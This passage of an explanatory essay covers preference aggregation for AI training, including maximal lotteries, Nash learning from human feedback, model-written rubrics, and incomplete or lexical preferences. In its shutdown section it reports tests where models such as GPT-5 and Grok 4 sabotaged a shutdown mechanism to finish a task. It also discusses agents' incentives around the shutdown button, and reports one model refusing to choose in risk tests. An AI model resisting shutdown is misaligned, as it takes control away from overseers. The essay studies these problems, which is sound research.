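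Whoever writes the ballot would then have a lot of influence. Suppose 60% of residents prefer booking order to a lottery, and someone adds a second lottery at a slightly less convenient time, which everyone ranks just below the first. Under a Borda count, the first lottery would win, just as adding a third response changed which one training favoured. Copeland's rule would still choose booking order, because a majority prefers it to each lottery. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates are common in language-model data, since a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. A model-drafted list of principles probably contains near-duplicates too.

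Who votes also matters. A clinic that surveys patients during their appointments misses people who couldn't get one. Surveying more patients won't help, because biases of this kind persist however large the sample is, as Rodemann and colleagues stress. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that on some questions the people most affected should have more weight, or even a veto, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. That seems sensible for the clinic, though the town might then argue about who is most affected.

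### Agreeing on norms for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected by an AI system should negotiate norms for the job it does, rather than have it aim at their combined preferences. The clinic's assistant might have to put urgent cases first and draw lots between patients with similar needs. It might also have to refuse requests for a doctor of a particular ethnicity unless the patient has a medical or personal reason that the town accepts. People can agree to such norms for different reasons. Someone who cares only about results, for example, may accept the draw because it is quick and hard to manipulate.

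The norms still contain trade-offs. If "similar needs" covers patients whose needs differ by up to two days, the assistant draws lots between Carla and Dan and gives up one day of health on average. The two-day threshold limits how much health the assistant will give up for fairness, just as a weight in a utility function would. But the threshold is easier to discuss, because residents can judge it without knowing anything about utility functions.

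When people disagree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI could follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to, and that groups can run separate systems when those systems hardly affect anyone else. Separate systems won't help a clinic whose patients are competing for the same appointments. Hypothetical agreement might help, but somebody has to work out what people would agree to, and that person's own views may well bias the conclusion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous when a system imposes large burdens on others. They hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards, and they argue that norms are still far easier to agree on than a ranking of every outcome.

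### Should a high-stakes system have an exact objective?

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems should not have exact objectives when they make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, and allotting doctors' time is one of the examples. The argument starts from a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Any complete ranking of possible populations implies at least one of six conclusions, which Eckersley states informally:

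- *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.
- *Sadistic Conclusion*: adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people who are almost as happy as those already there.
- *Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion*: a population can be better than a perfectly equal one of the same size despite having less total wellbeing and less equality.
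- *Anti-Dominance*: a population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off.
- *Anti-Addition*: adding a group of people can be bad when adding a larger and worse-off group would be better.
- *Extreme Priority*: no number of new, very happy lives can make up for one person's welfare falling from just above zero to just below it.

Someone who rejects all six has to rank certain populations in a cycle. Eckersley considers accepting one of them, as some philosophers do, but thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into an AI with so little consensus about which to accept. Learning the objective from people's comparisons wouldn't avoid the problem, because the comparisons would contain the same conflict. Eckersley would therefore make the objective uncertain, either by leaving some pairs unranked or by giving each ranking a probability.

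The clinic example shows how much uncertainty this takes. Suppose Dan booked first, and the staff insist on three judgements. Choosing Carla is better than drawing lots, because it prevents more illness. Drawing lots is better than going by booking order, because it gives both patients a chance. Going by booking order is better than choosing Carla, because Dan has waited longer. If the assistant leaves only one of these pairs unranked, the other two judgements imply a ranking for it by transitivity, so the assistant must leave at least two unranked. If it instead assigns probabilities to rankings, each possible ranking violates at least one judgement. The three probabilities of violation therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. For a cycle with k steps, Eckersley's bound is 1/k.

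The proofs are sound, but they support less than Eckersley wants. Four of the six conclusions involve populations of different sizes, so they don't arise when the clinic's patients already exist. With a fixed set of patients, ranking by total wellbeing avoids the other two. Arrhenius's theorem would matter to a clinic that allocates fertility treatment, and Eckersley mentions fertility. In other cases the argument must rely on conflicts like the staff's, and the staff may decide on reflection that one of their judgements was too strong.

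Uncertainty doesn't satisfy the conflicting principles either. The staff said that choosing Carla is better than drawing lots. An assistant that treats the two as incomparable, or is only two-thirds sure which is better, still departs from their ranking, though less than one that reverses it. The appointment also has to go to someone. Eckersley admits that acting on unranked options is the largest difficulty, and his suggestions include asking a person, looking for a better option and choosing at random. Choosing at random isn't neutral here, because a random draw is one of the options in dispute. If the assistant instead gives each view a probability and a scale of value, then picks the option with the highest average, it has a single exact objective again.

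Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with exact, open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents uncertain about their objectives won't unless others threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof. An agent could be unsure about fairness in clinics and still be sure that nobody should switch it off. The argument does support having an assistant tell the staff when its ranking depends on a disputed principle and, if there is time, letting them decide.

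### Who writes the criteria in practice?

Developers mostly write the criteria themselves or have a language model do it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents on how their models should behave. These are much like norms for a role, except that the developer writes them. Halpern and colleagues note that such a document, often called a constitution, is a way of combining people's views about principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict. Some projects ask the public. In 2023, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, and trained a model on the result. Organisers of these projects still decide whom to invite and how to turn the votes into training data.

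*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* uses a dataset called *WildChecklists*, for which the language model Qwen2.5-72B wrote checklists for 130,000 user instructions and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers wrote only one item themselves, which requires the response to address the request directly and suit its context. They added it to every list with a weight of 100. Because the model derives the other items from the user's instruction, they mostly cover what that user wants. If Dan asks for the earliest possible appointment, his checklist will probably cover whether he got it, but not whether Carla had a fair chance. This may partly explain why the better response got the higher checklist score in only 71% of the safety comparisons in a standard test, while a leading reward model scored the better response higher in 93%. The researchers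 say they did not design the method for safety.

Model-written criteria can also miss what people care about in an ordinary request. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses for *RubricBench*, choosing many of them because the worse response looked better on the surface. Judge models compared each pair using either rubrics they had written themselves or rubrics written by human experts. Seven judges agreed with the human verdict 47% to 60% of the time with their own rubrics and 73% to 85% of the time with the experts' rubrics. In one pair, a user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric rewarded the response that asked for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded the one that assumed 3% and did the arithmetic.

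Having models write more rubrics or revise them did not close the gap with human rubrics, but a better way of choosing criteria nearly did. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a method that looks for criteria that separate better responses from worse ones, instead of describing a good response in general. It reached 82.8%, within 0.3 points of human rubrics. But *RubricBench* provides little evidence about disputed attributes, because after two experts drafted each rubric, a senior reviewer kept only the criteria with consensus and removed the subjective ones. That review might have removed a fair draw as a criterion.

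### How much does the choice of criteria change a model?

The checklist researchers trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on preferences based on different criteria. The same larger model judged the responses each time. The table shows scores out of 100 on two instruction-following tests.

| Criteria used in training | Rules about format and wording (IFEval) | Open-ended requirements (InFoBench) |
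|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Four fixed qualities, such as honesty | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Checklists written from the instruction alone | 76.9 | 84.3 |
| Checklists written after seeing sample responses | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Switching from fixed qualities to checklists changed the score on the second test by about four points. How the larger model wrote the checklists hardly affected that score, and the researchers warn that small differences on IFEval are probably noise. Both tests measure how well a model follows instructions, so the effect on a model's views about something like fairness could be much larger, or smaller.

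*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to clinical practice, although it changed only the prompt and did no training. It gave ten models 400 clinical dilemmas, with either no constitution or one of three. The other nine models gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. Guidance from the World Health Organization, which stresses autonomy and fair access, raised the average score for justice from 1.36 to 1.53. A simple instruction to do no harm lowered it to 1.33. Scores for doing good were already close to 2 and barely changed.

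The WHO guidance produced the best overall score for eight of the ten models, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25. The judges agreed least about justice. They assessed whether an answer considered the fair distribution of resources, so an answer that recommends drawing lots and one that recommends treating Carla could both get full marks. The scores therefore show that a constitution can make a model talk more about fairness, but they don't show which view of fairness the model takes.

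Rewording a constitution seems to matter much less than changing its principles. *EigenBench* (2025) had five models each write a constitution based on the same ten principles of conservatism, then ranked the models by how well they followed each version. Scores varied between versions by a standard deviation of at most 16 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 16-point lead means winning about 52% of the time.

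Inferring principles from people's comparisons can still leave a designer to choose between different sets of principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a test in which two language models inferred principles from the same human preferences. One model's principles were mainly about understanding the user's concerns and relationships, while the other's were more about practical advice and avoiding repetition. The two sets predicted people's preferences almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%, so the data gave the designer hardly any reason to prefer one.

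Yang and colleagues suggest choosing a constitution separately for each model. Their procedure rejects any constitution that lowers one of the four scores by more than 0.1, then picks the one that does best on whichever principle has priority. It would have rejected the WHO guidance for Llama-3-8B. A trial on 30 dilemmas is usually enough. But the clinic has to specify which principle has priority.

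## Can an AI be trained on cyclic preferences without repairing them?

Suppose the clinic can't decide which principle has priority, so it asks the town's residents to compare three rules for giving out the last appointment: treat the sicker patient, draw lots, or go by booking order. The residents split into three equal groups, as in the Condorcet paradox, and each group puts a different rule first. Every resident's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds prefer treating the sicker patient to drawing lots, two-thirds prefer drawing lots to booking order, and two-thirds prefer booking order to treating the sicker patient.

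No resident has a reason to take back a choice, so there is no mistake to correct. Adding each judge's group to the description would remove the cycle, but this wouldn't help much because the clinic still needs one rule for everyone.

In this situation, a small change in group sizes can completely change the policy that ordinary reward training produces. If 34% of people put the sicker patient first and the other two groups have 33% each, the sicker-patient rule gets the highest reward, and a policy that maximises reward always follows it. If the group that puts lots first has the extra point instead, the policy always draws lots. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* to argue for a policy that mixes the three options almost equally and changes only slightly when the group sizes change slightly.

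### A lottery that no option beats

The mixture they have in mind comes from a game. Write the margin of x over y as

M(x, y) = P(x ≻ y) − P(y ≻ x),

so that an 80–20 majority has a margin of 0.6. Two players each choose an option, or a set of probabilities for choosing one. The first player receives the margin of her option over the other player's, and the second loses the same amount. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing her probabilities alone. This game treats both players alike, so they can use the same probabilities and each expects to win nothing. Those probabilities are a *maximal lottery*. If p is a maximal lottery, then for every other lottery q,

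Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y) ≥ 0.

According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered these lotteries in 1965, Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984, and several other researchers have rediscovered them since. A computer can find one quickly by linear programming.

Suppose A beats B 80–20, B beats C 60–40, and C beats A 60–40. Five people with consistent rankings could produce these majorities: two rank the options A, B, C, one ranks them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. The margins are:

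| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The maximal lottery gives A 20%, B 20% and C 60%. Its expected margins are:

Against A: 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0

Against B: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0

Against C: 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0

No single option beats the lottery, so no mixture of options does either. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) includes an election with the same three-fifths, one-fifth, one-fifth split, and notes that the maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd.

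C gets most of the weight even though A has the biggest win. The game is like rock-paper-scissors, with A as rock, B as scissors and C as paper. If rock wins 60 cents from scissors and the other two wins pay only 20 cents, rock becomes tempting, so players should guard against it by playing paper more often. Against A, each B in the lottery loses 0.6 and each C gains only 0.2, so the lottery needs three times as much C as B to break even. Against B, each A gains 0.6 and each C loses 0.2, so it also needs three times as much C as A. In any three-way cycle, an option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beat B unanimously, C's share would rise to about 71% and A's would fall to 14%, which A's supporters might find hard to accept. A reward model would score A highest, because A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, even though most people prefer C to A.

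The lottery also doesn't give each option a share that matches its support. Picking one of the five people at random and following their ranking would do so, giving A 40%, B 20% and C 40%. With only two options and a 51–49 split, the maximal lottery chooses the more popular option every time. More generally, it puts all its weight on the Condorcet winner when there is one. So Munos and colleagues' claim that this approach reflects the diversity of people's preferences holds for their nearly equal groups, but not for every divided population.

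The mixture can also change suddenly. If B beats C only 51–49, with the other two majorities as before, the lottery gives C about 73%, B 24% and A 2%. If two people in a hundred then switch from preferring B to preferring C, C beats B 51–49, becomes a Condorcet winner and gets 100%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that the lottery can shift noticeably even when no majority reverses, and proposes choosing a lottery that does as well as possible under the worst of several plausible mixes of people.

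### Nash learning and self-play

Nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt and solve a linear program over them, so Munos and colleagues turn the game into a training method, Nash learning from human feedback. They first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for the policy

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

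where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the solution is the maximal lottery over all responses up to a given length, with ties counting as half a win.

With cyclic data, a reward model's scores depend on how often the judges compare each pair, as in the earlier Condorcet example. The preference model avoids this problem because its best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer each response, however often the judges compare other pairs. With limited data, the model will still be less accurate on pairs unlike those in its training data.

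If training always moved to the best reply to the current policy, it would cycle from A to C to B and back to A instead of reaching the equilibrium. To avoid this, Munos and colleagues penalize both players for drifting from a reference model, which guarantees a single equilibrium. They also have the policy compete against a blend of itself and the reference model, and prove that in a simplified setting the latest policy approaches that equilibrium. Developers therefore don't need to store every earlier version, which would take up a lot of memory.

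In a test on summarising text, the best blend gave the reference model a weight of 12.5%. The policy trained against that blend won 60% of comparisons with an ordinary reward-trained policy, as judged by a large language model. In the same comparison, a policy trained only against itself won 49%, and one trained only against the reference model won 15%. Munos and colleagues say these figures don't establish which approach is better, because they didn't tune the settings for each method and the preference and reward models may differ in quality.

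The penalty also moves the equilibrium away from the maximal lottery. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that another method reaches the original equilibrium without a penalty, provided some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. That condition is hard to meet when the possible responses include gibberish, which would lose to the equilibrium and so have zero probability in it.

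*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) simplifies training further by using one agent. The game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, so two copies that start out the same and follow the same rule will always make the same changes, and the second copy is unnecessary. The agent produces several responses, a judge compares them in pairs, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

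This reward changes as the policy does. If the policy starts with equal shares of A, B and C, A wins 57% of comparisons, C 50% and B 43%, so A becomes more common. When the shares reach 60% A, 10% B and 30% C, C wins 55% and A only 50%, so the policy starts to move towards C. At the maximal lottery, all three win half the time. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over training approaches the lottery, but the current policy may keep circling it.

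Swamy and colleagues saw this circling in a simulation of a four-legged robot. The judge preferred each finishing direction to the one 45 degrees behind it, so every direction lost to another. During training, the robot's finishing positions traced full circles. A developer who kept only one version would get a robot that favoured one direction instead of an even mixture of directions. In a simpler test with three groups of judges and three options, the method came very close to the exact lottery, while training with a reward model usually produced a policy that chose the same option every time. Swamy and colleagues tested simulated control tasks, not language models.

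### Replacing the score with a vector

Running a model on every pair of responses is slow when there are many responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead represents each response as a vector (a list of numbers) and computes every comparison from the vectors, so the model has to process each response only once.

The simplest version uses two numbers, which place each response at a point on a circle. If response i is at angle aᵢ and response j at angle aⱼ, the preference score is

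s(i, j) = sin(aᵢ − aⱼ),

and the probability that i beats j is σ(s), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Responses at 0, 120 and 240 degrees form a cycle, because each has a score of about 0.87 against the one 120 degrees behind it, which means a 70% chance of winning. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that vectors of length 2k can represent any pattern of preference scores among k responses. As *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the model also uses the prompt to decide how much weight each pair of numbers in the vector gets.

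But suppose a fourth response is clearly better than the three in the cycle. To beat all of them, it would need to be less than 180 degrees ahead of each, and there is no such place on the circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors can solve any particular case like this, but that for every fixed length there is some cycle that leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. They therefore give each response both an ordinary score r and a vector v:

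s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic part(vᵢ, vⱼ).

The cyclic part can't exceed a fixed limit, so a response with a high enough score beats everything in the cycle.

In the worked example, the preference scores are the logarithms of the majorities' odds, about 1.39 for A over B and 0.41 each for B over C and C over A. Subtracting the differences between ordinary scores of 0.33 for A, 0 for C and −0.33 for B leaves an even cycle, with 0.73 each for A over B, B over C and C over A. The designer can then see how much of the pattern a ranking explains.

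The separation is less clean in practice because it requires the vectors to average zero. They didn't in one trained model that Huang and colleagues checked, so some of the ranking had probably ended up in the cyclic part. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the best of several responses, their model built on the small Gemma-2B scored 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best vector model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 71.0%, and the other two both scored 70.1%. These gains are modest, but a test with correct answers may contain few cycles for the vectors to capture.

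Huang and colleagues also use the two parts to guide training. In round t, they multiply the ordinary part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the policy first learns what nearly everyone prefers. After three rounds, a policy trained this way with the Gemma model won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, against 42.1% with the vector model and 40.9% with Bradley–Terry. But the cyclic part has only 42% of its full weight in the third round, so the result is weak evidence that learning from cycles caused the improvement.

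### Several cyclic criteria at once

A checklist complicates the game because preferences can be cyclic even within a single item, as Zhang and colleagues found. They want a policy that holds up against alternatives whichever item the judge uses. An opponent can then choose both a policy and the item used for the comparison, and von Neumann's theorem no longer applies.

Suppose one criterion always favours A over B and another always favours B over A. If the AI has to commit to a policy first, its best policy is to give each answer half the time. The opponent then always gives A and picks the first criterion. The AI ties when it gives A and loses when it gives B, so its win rate is only 25%, counting ties as half a win. If the opponent has to commit first, the AI can copy the opponent's policy and get a 50% win rate on both criteria. With a single criterion, the order wouldn't matter. Self-play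 depends on the order not mattering, so it can't simply be extended to several criteria.

An opponent free to choose any policy and any criterion could also make every policy look bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the opponent for moving away from a reference model. For criterion k, the best opponent then has a simple formula:

π′(y′) ∝ π_ref(y′) exp(−P_k(π ≻ y′)/β),

where P_k(π ≻ y′) is the chance that the policy being trained beats response y′ on that criterion. The opponent gives the reference model's responses, but favours those that the policy tends to lose to. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and the policy beats the first 80% of the time and the second 40%. With β = 1, the opponent gives the second response 60% of the time, and with β = 0.2 it does so 88% of the time. Because the formula gives the opponent directly, nobody has to train a second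 model.

The policy's value on each criterion, after including the opponent's penalty, is

V_k = −β log E[exp(−P_k(π ≻ y′)/β)],

averaged over the reference model's responses. For each prompt, the method calculates this value for every item on the checklist and trains on the item with the lowest. In the example with β = 0.2, the value is about 0.51. If the policy beat both responses 55% of the time on a second criterion, its value there would be 0.55. The method would therefore work on the first criterion, even though the policy's average win rate is higher there. As the policy improves on one item, another may become the worst, and training moves on to that one.

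Choosing the worst item keeps a response from making up for not mentioning an ambulance by giving six pieces of general advice. But the method also treats every item as equally important. If a policy scores lowest on tone and only slightly higher on safety, the method will train it on tone.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and compared it with four alternatives. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. The adjusted scores correct for a judge's bias toward certain styles or long answers.

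| | Arena-Hard | Adjusted for style | AlpacaEval | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Checklist with fixed weights | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| One verdict on the whole checklist | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Worst item, opponent fixed at the reference | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| Full method | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

The full method came first on three measures and second on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, behind the version with one overall verdict. The comparison with the fixed opponent is the most relevant to cycles because it isolates the effect of letting the opponent adapt, which improved the scores by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The large lead over fixed weights on the last measure is less reliable because Zhang and colleagues used their own reimplementation of the fixed-weights method, and the version its inventors released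 scored 28.1 on the same test.

With a smaller 3B model, the full method came first on all four measures. On five other tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, the 7B model's average fell from 72.6 to 71.7. The results suggest that the method trains a good chatbot, but they don't show whether people are happier with its answers on the prompts where preferences form cycles.

### Strength of preference

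Like the Borda count, a maximal lottery depends on how many people prefer each option, not on how much they care. In the earlier example, where 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, the lottery selects A every time if everyone always picks their favourite. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* notes that several authors use even less information, recording only which option won each comparison and not the margin. In the worked example, that would give each of the three options a probability of one third.

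Real judges choose less consistently when they care little about the difference, which helps the lottery pick the option with higher average utility. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and a judge picks the option she prefers with probability σ(10d), where d is the difference in utility. If 60% of judges prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 1, the first group will choose A only 73% of the time, while the second will almost always choose B. B wins 56% of the comparisons, so the lottery picks B, which is also better on average.

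This gives Nash learning a guarantee. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. If a large number η replaces the 10 in the example, this ratio is about η/2 for Nash learning and at least about η for reward training. Halpern and colleagues explain that no method can do better than η/2 with one anonymous comparison from each judge. When training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the ratio for reward training can be unbounded, depending on which pairs the judges compare. Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to policies that drift no further than its own.

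So Nash learning does as well as possible with poor information, but the result may still be poor. If η is 20, the ratio is 10, and people could get only a tenth of the available utility. The guarantee also concerns the worst case. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning is more pessimistic than reward training because it optimizes against an adversarial opponent, and questions whether that is the right goal for a language model. Someone asking for a recipe isn't looking for a policy that beats the assistant's.

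### Different answers to the same question

A policy that follows the lottery may give B to one person and C to the next, or both to the same person on different days. This may be harmless for recipe suggestions, but patients would have good reason to complain if a clinic's rule changed from day to day.

The usual defence of a lottery is that every fixed choice in a cycle goes against some majority, so letting chance decide is at least even-handed. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes a discussion of such lotteries in elections, which called them as fair as anything could be but added that the public would first have to be consulted, and perhaps educated. The defence is weaker after the draw. In the worked example, B comes up one time in five, and four people in five would then rather have had A, even though that majority had no objection to the lottery.

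The clinic could at least draw a rule at random once, publish it and keep it for a year. An assistant could save its first answer for each user. This makes the behaviour predictable for each person and keeps the mixture across many people or years, but it doesn't satisfy anyone who objects to the rule drawn. Apart from exact ties, the problem arises only when there is no Condorcet winner. If the designer finds one, they can use it every time.

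### Cycles that come from mistakes

The margins don't show why a cycle exists. Training treats the residents' disagreement about fairness in the same way as a tired judge's slip.

Random errors matter less as the data grow. Suppose 55% of people prefer one response to another. With 100 comparisons, the chance that most of the sample prefers the other response is about 13%, and such a reversal could create a false cycle. With 1,000 comparisons, the chance is below 0.1%. Noise can still slow self-play. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the judge's answers at random, their method matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, because it had no separate model to average out the errors. They suggest that learning a preference model during training might help.

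*Voting with the Graph* (2025) instead removes cycles from a language model's judgments before training. Its guarantees assume that a true ranking exists and that most cycles come from random errors. The paper acknowledges that the method may discard valid preferences when responses are good in different ways. Chawla and colleagues found more inconsistency than one ranking with independent noise could produce, which is evidence against the random-error assumption. But repeated mistakes, such as a model's confusion about the size of Denver, can also produce regular patterns, and more data would only make Nash learning reproduce them more accurately.

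Before choosing either method, a designer can therefore sample the cycles and have judges compare the same responses again, one criterion at a time. If the flat-hunter ranks X first for size, Y for price and Z for distance, and gives the same rankings a week later, she has reasons for her cycle. If her answers about size alone form a cycle, at least one of them is wrong, and measuring the flats would show which.

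## Can an AI act on incomplete or risk-sensitive preferences without being exploited?

Nash learning does not require transitivity. A designer could instead keep transitivity and give up completeness, continuity or independence. Each proposal has defenders, and all face the objection that a money pump could exploit the agent.

### Leaving some options unranked

Completeness implies that if neither of two options is better, they are equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a standard test for cases where this seems wrong. Suppose you are choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, and a cheaper one in Lisbon, and you prefer neither. If they were equally good, taking €5 off the Lisbon holiday would make you prefer it. If it doesn't, the two holidays are incomparable.

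Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise such cases. An agent that adds up weighted scores for price and architecture will always rate one holiday higher or rate them exactly equal. Another common method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if some other option is at least as good on every objective and better on one. It would keep both holidays, but it would also keep them if they were equally good. It even keeps options that nobody would hesitate to reject. In Wang's example, a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, it keeps the cake because the cake is better in one respect.

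A designer can avoid both faults by giving the agent a range of weights. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for price and 4 for architecture, Barcelona scores 4 and 8, and the agent considers every weight on architecture from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on price. It prefers one option to another only if that option scores higher at every weight. Lisbon scores 6.8 to Barcelona's 5.2 when architecture has a weight of 0.3, and the scores reverse at 0.7, so the agent leaves the two unranked. Raising Lisbon's price score to 8.5 doesn't change this. Two options are equally good only if they tie at every weight, and the cake loses at every weight that anyone would include. The designer still has to choose the range, and people may disagree about that as much as about a single weight.

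Most training data is collected without letting people leave two options unranked. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study what an assistant learns from someone who is forced to choose. In their model, the assistant can take a proposed action, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can approve the action or switch the assistant off. Its goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to learn from the person's choices. If the person always chooses what is best for them, the assistant never has a reason to avoid their supervision. If the person makes mistakes, the assistant will defer only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

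For example, suppose the assistant is certain that an action would benefit her by 1, and thinks she judges suggestions correctly 60% of the time. Deferring gains 0.6 on average and acting gains 1, so it acts. Now suppose it thinks the action is equally likely to benefit or harm her by 1. Acting gains nothing on average, while deferring gains 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so it defers.

Someone who must choose between incomparable options will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the assistant then sees her as a person who makes mistakes. In the example, if she seemed to judge correctly only half the time, the assistant would gain nothing by asking her. A questionnaire that forces a choice can therefore make an assistant less likely to consult people, even though they had good reasons for wavering.

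The remedy is to let people select both options. In one of the paper's simulations, a person judged options by two hidden utility functions and kept any option that was best on at least one. The method recovered both functions from 100 of her choices, up to changes of scale that don't affect her choices, but the designer had specified in advance that there were two.

### Strict priorities

An agent that violates continuity can put one objective absolutely ahead of another. Shakerinava and colleagues build on a 1954 theorem by the mathematician Melvin Hausner, which shows that if preferences satisfy the other three axioms, expected utilities can still represent them, but each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of a single one. The agent compares the first number on each list and looks at the next only if the first ones tie. In one of their examples, some moves carry a 10% risk of disaster.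 The agent takes the safer direction even though it gives up a larger reward, and goes for the reward when both directions are equally safe.

Benavoli and colleagues apply this to instructions that must come first, such as an order to shut down. If an agent counts obedience as worth 100 points and adds the points up, it will disobey for a task worth 101. They build on the philosopher Elliott Thornley's result that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get them to press it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Benavoli and colleagues propose making the value of shutting down depend on what the person has said, and ranking obedience above every task. They suggest that a developer's standing instructions, or system prompt, could take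 priority over users' requests in the same way.

Current training doesn't reliably produce such priorities. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which was supposed to give it more authority.

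The designer also has to specify the agent's top priority precisely. If it is only to obey shutdown orders, the agent could satisfy it by preventing anyone from giving one. Incomplete preferences might help. An agent that is indifferent between shutting down and staying on will start to care about the button once staying on is worth slightly more to it. If the agent instead finds the two outcomes incomparable, a small improvement to either won't make it prefer that one, so it has no reason to give anything up to influence the button.

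### Matching a user's attitude to risk

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán argued in 2024 that an AI agent should have whatever attitude to risk best serves its user's goals. If the user gives extra weight to the worst results, as Buchak's rule allows, an agent that weights results the same way will violate the independence axiom.

Before doing this, a developer has to know what attitude to risk a model already has. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 tokens. The amount at which a model switches to the sure option shows how cautious it is. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as perfect risk neutrality. Many of the newest models seem to calculate the average payoffs and choose the higher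 one, whatever the prize is. GPT-5.6 Sol was surprisingly insensitive even to legal and moral constraints in the scenarios.

Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models and responded more to the kind of decision it faced. It was also less stable, since its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or one at a time. The other three leading models in that test showed no such difference. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was so averse to risk that it often refused to choose. So newer models don't all become risk neutral, but a cautious user who picks one without checking may well get an agent that takes more risk than she would.

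The test can't show why a model or a person is cautious. Suppose someone is willing to swap the gamble for 5 tokens. She may value every token equally and weight probabilities by r(p) = p², as Rhoda does, which gives 0.25 × 20 = 5. Or she may follow expected utility theory and value an amount of tokens by its square root, which also gives 5. The two rules give the same value for every gamble that pays a single prize or nothing. But a gamble that pays either 5 tokens or 20 is worth 8.75 tokens under Rhoda's rule and 11.25 under the square-root rule. Only Rhoda's rule violates independence, so a developer who wants to match a user's preferences needs to include gambles with two nonzero prizes. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two sources of caution. They also used only even odds, and say that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as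 an agent.

### Running the money pump

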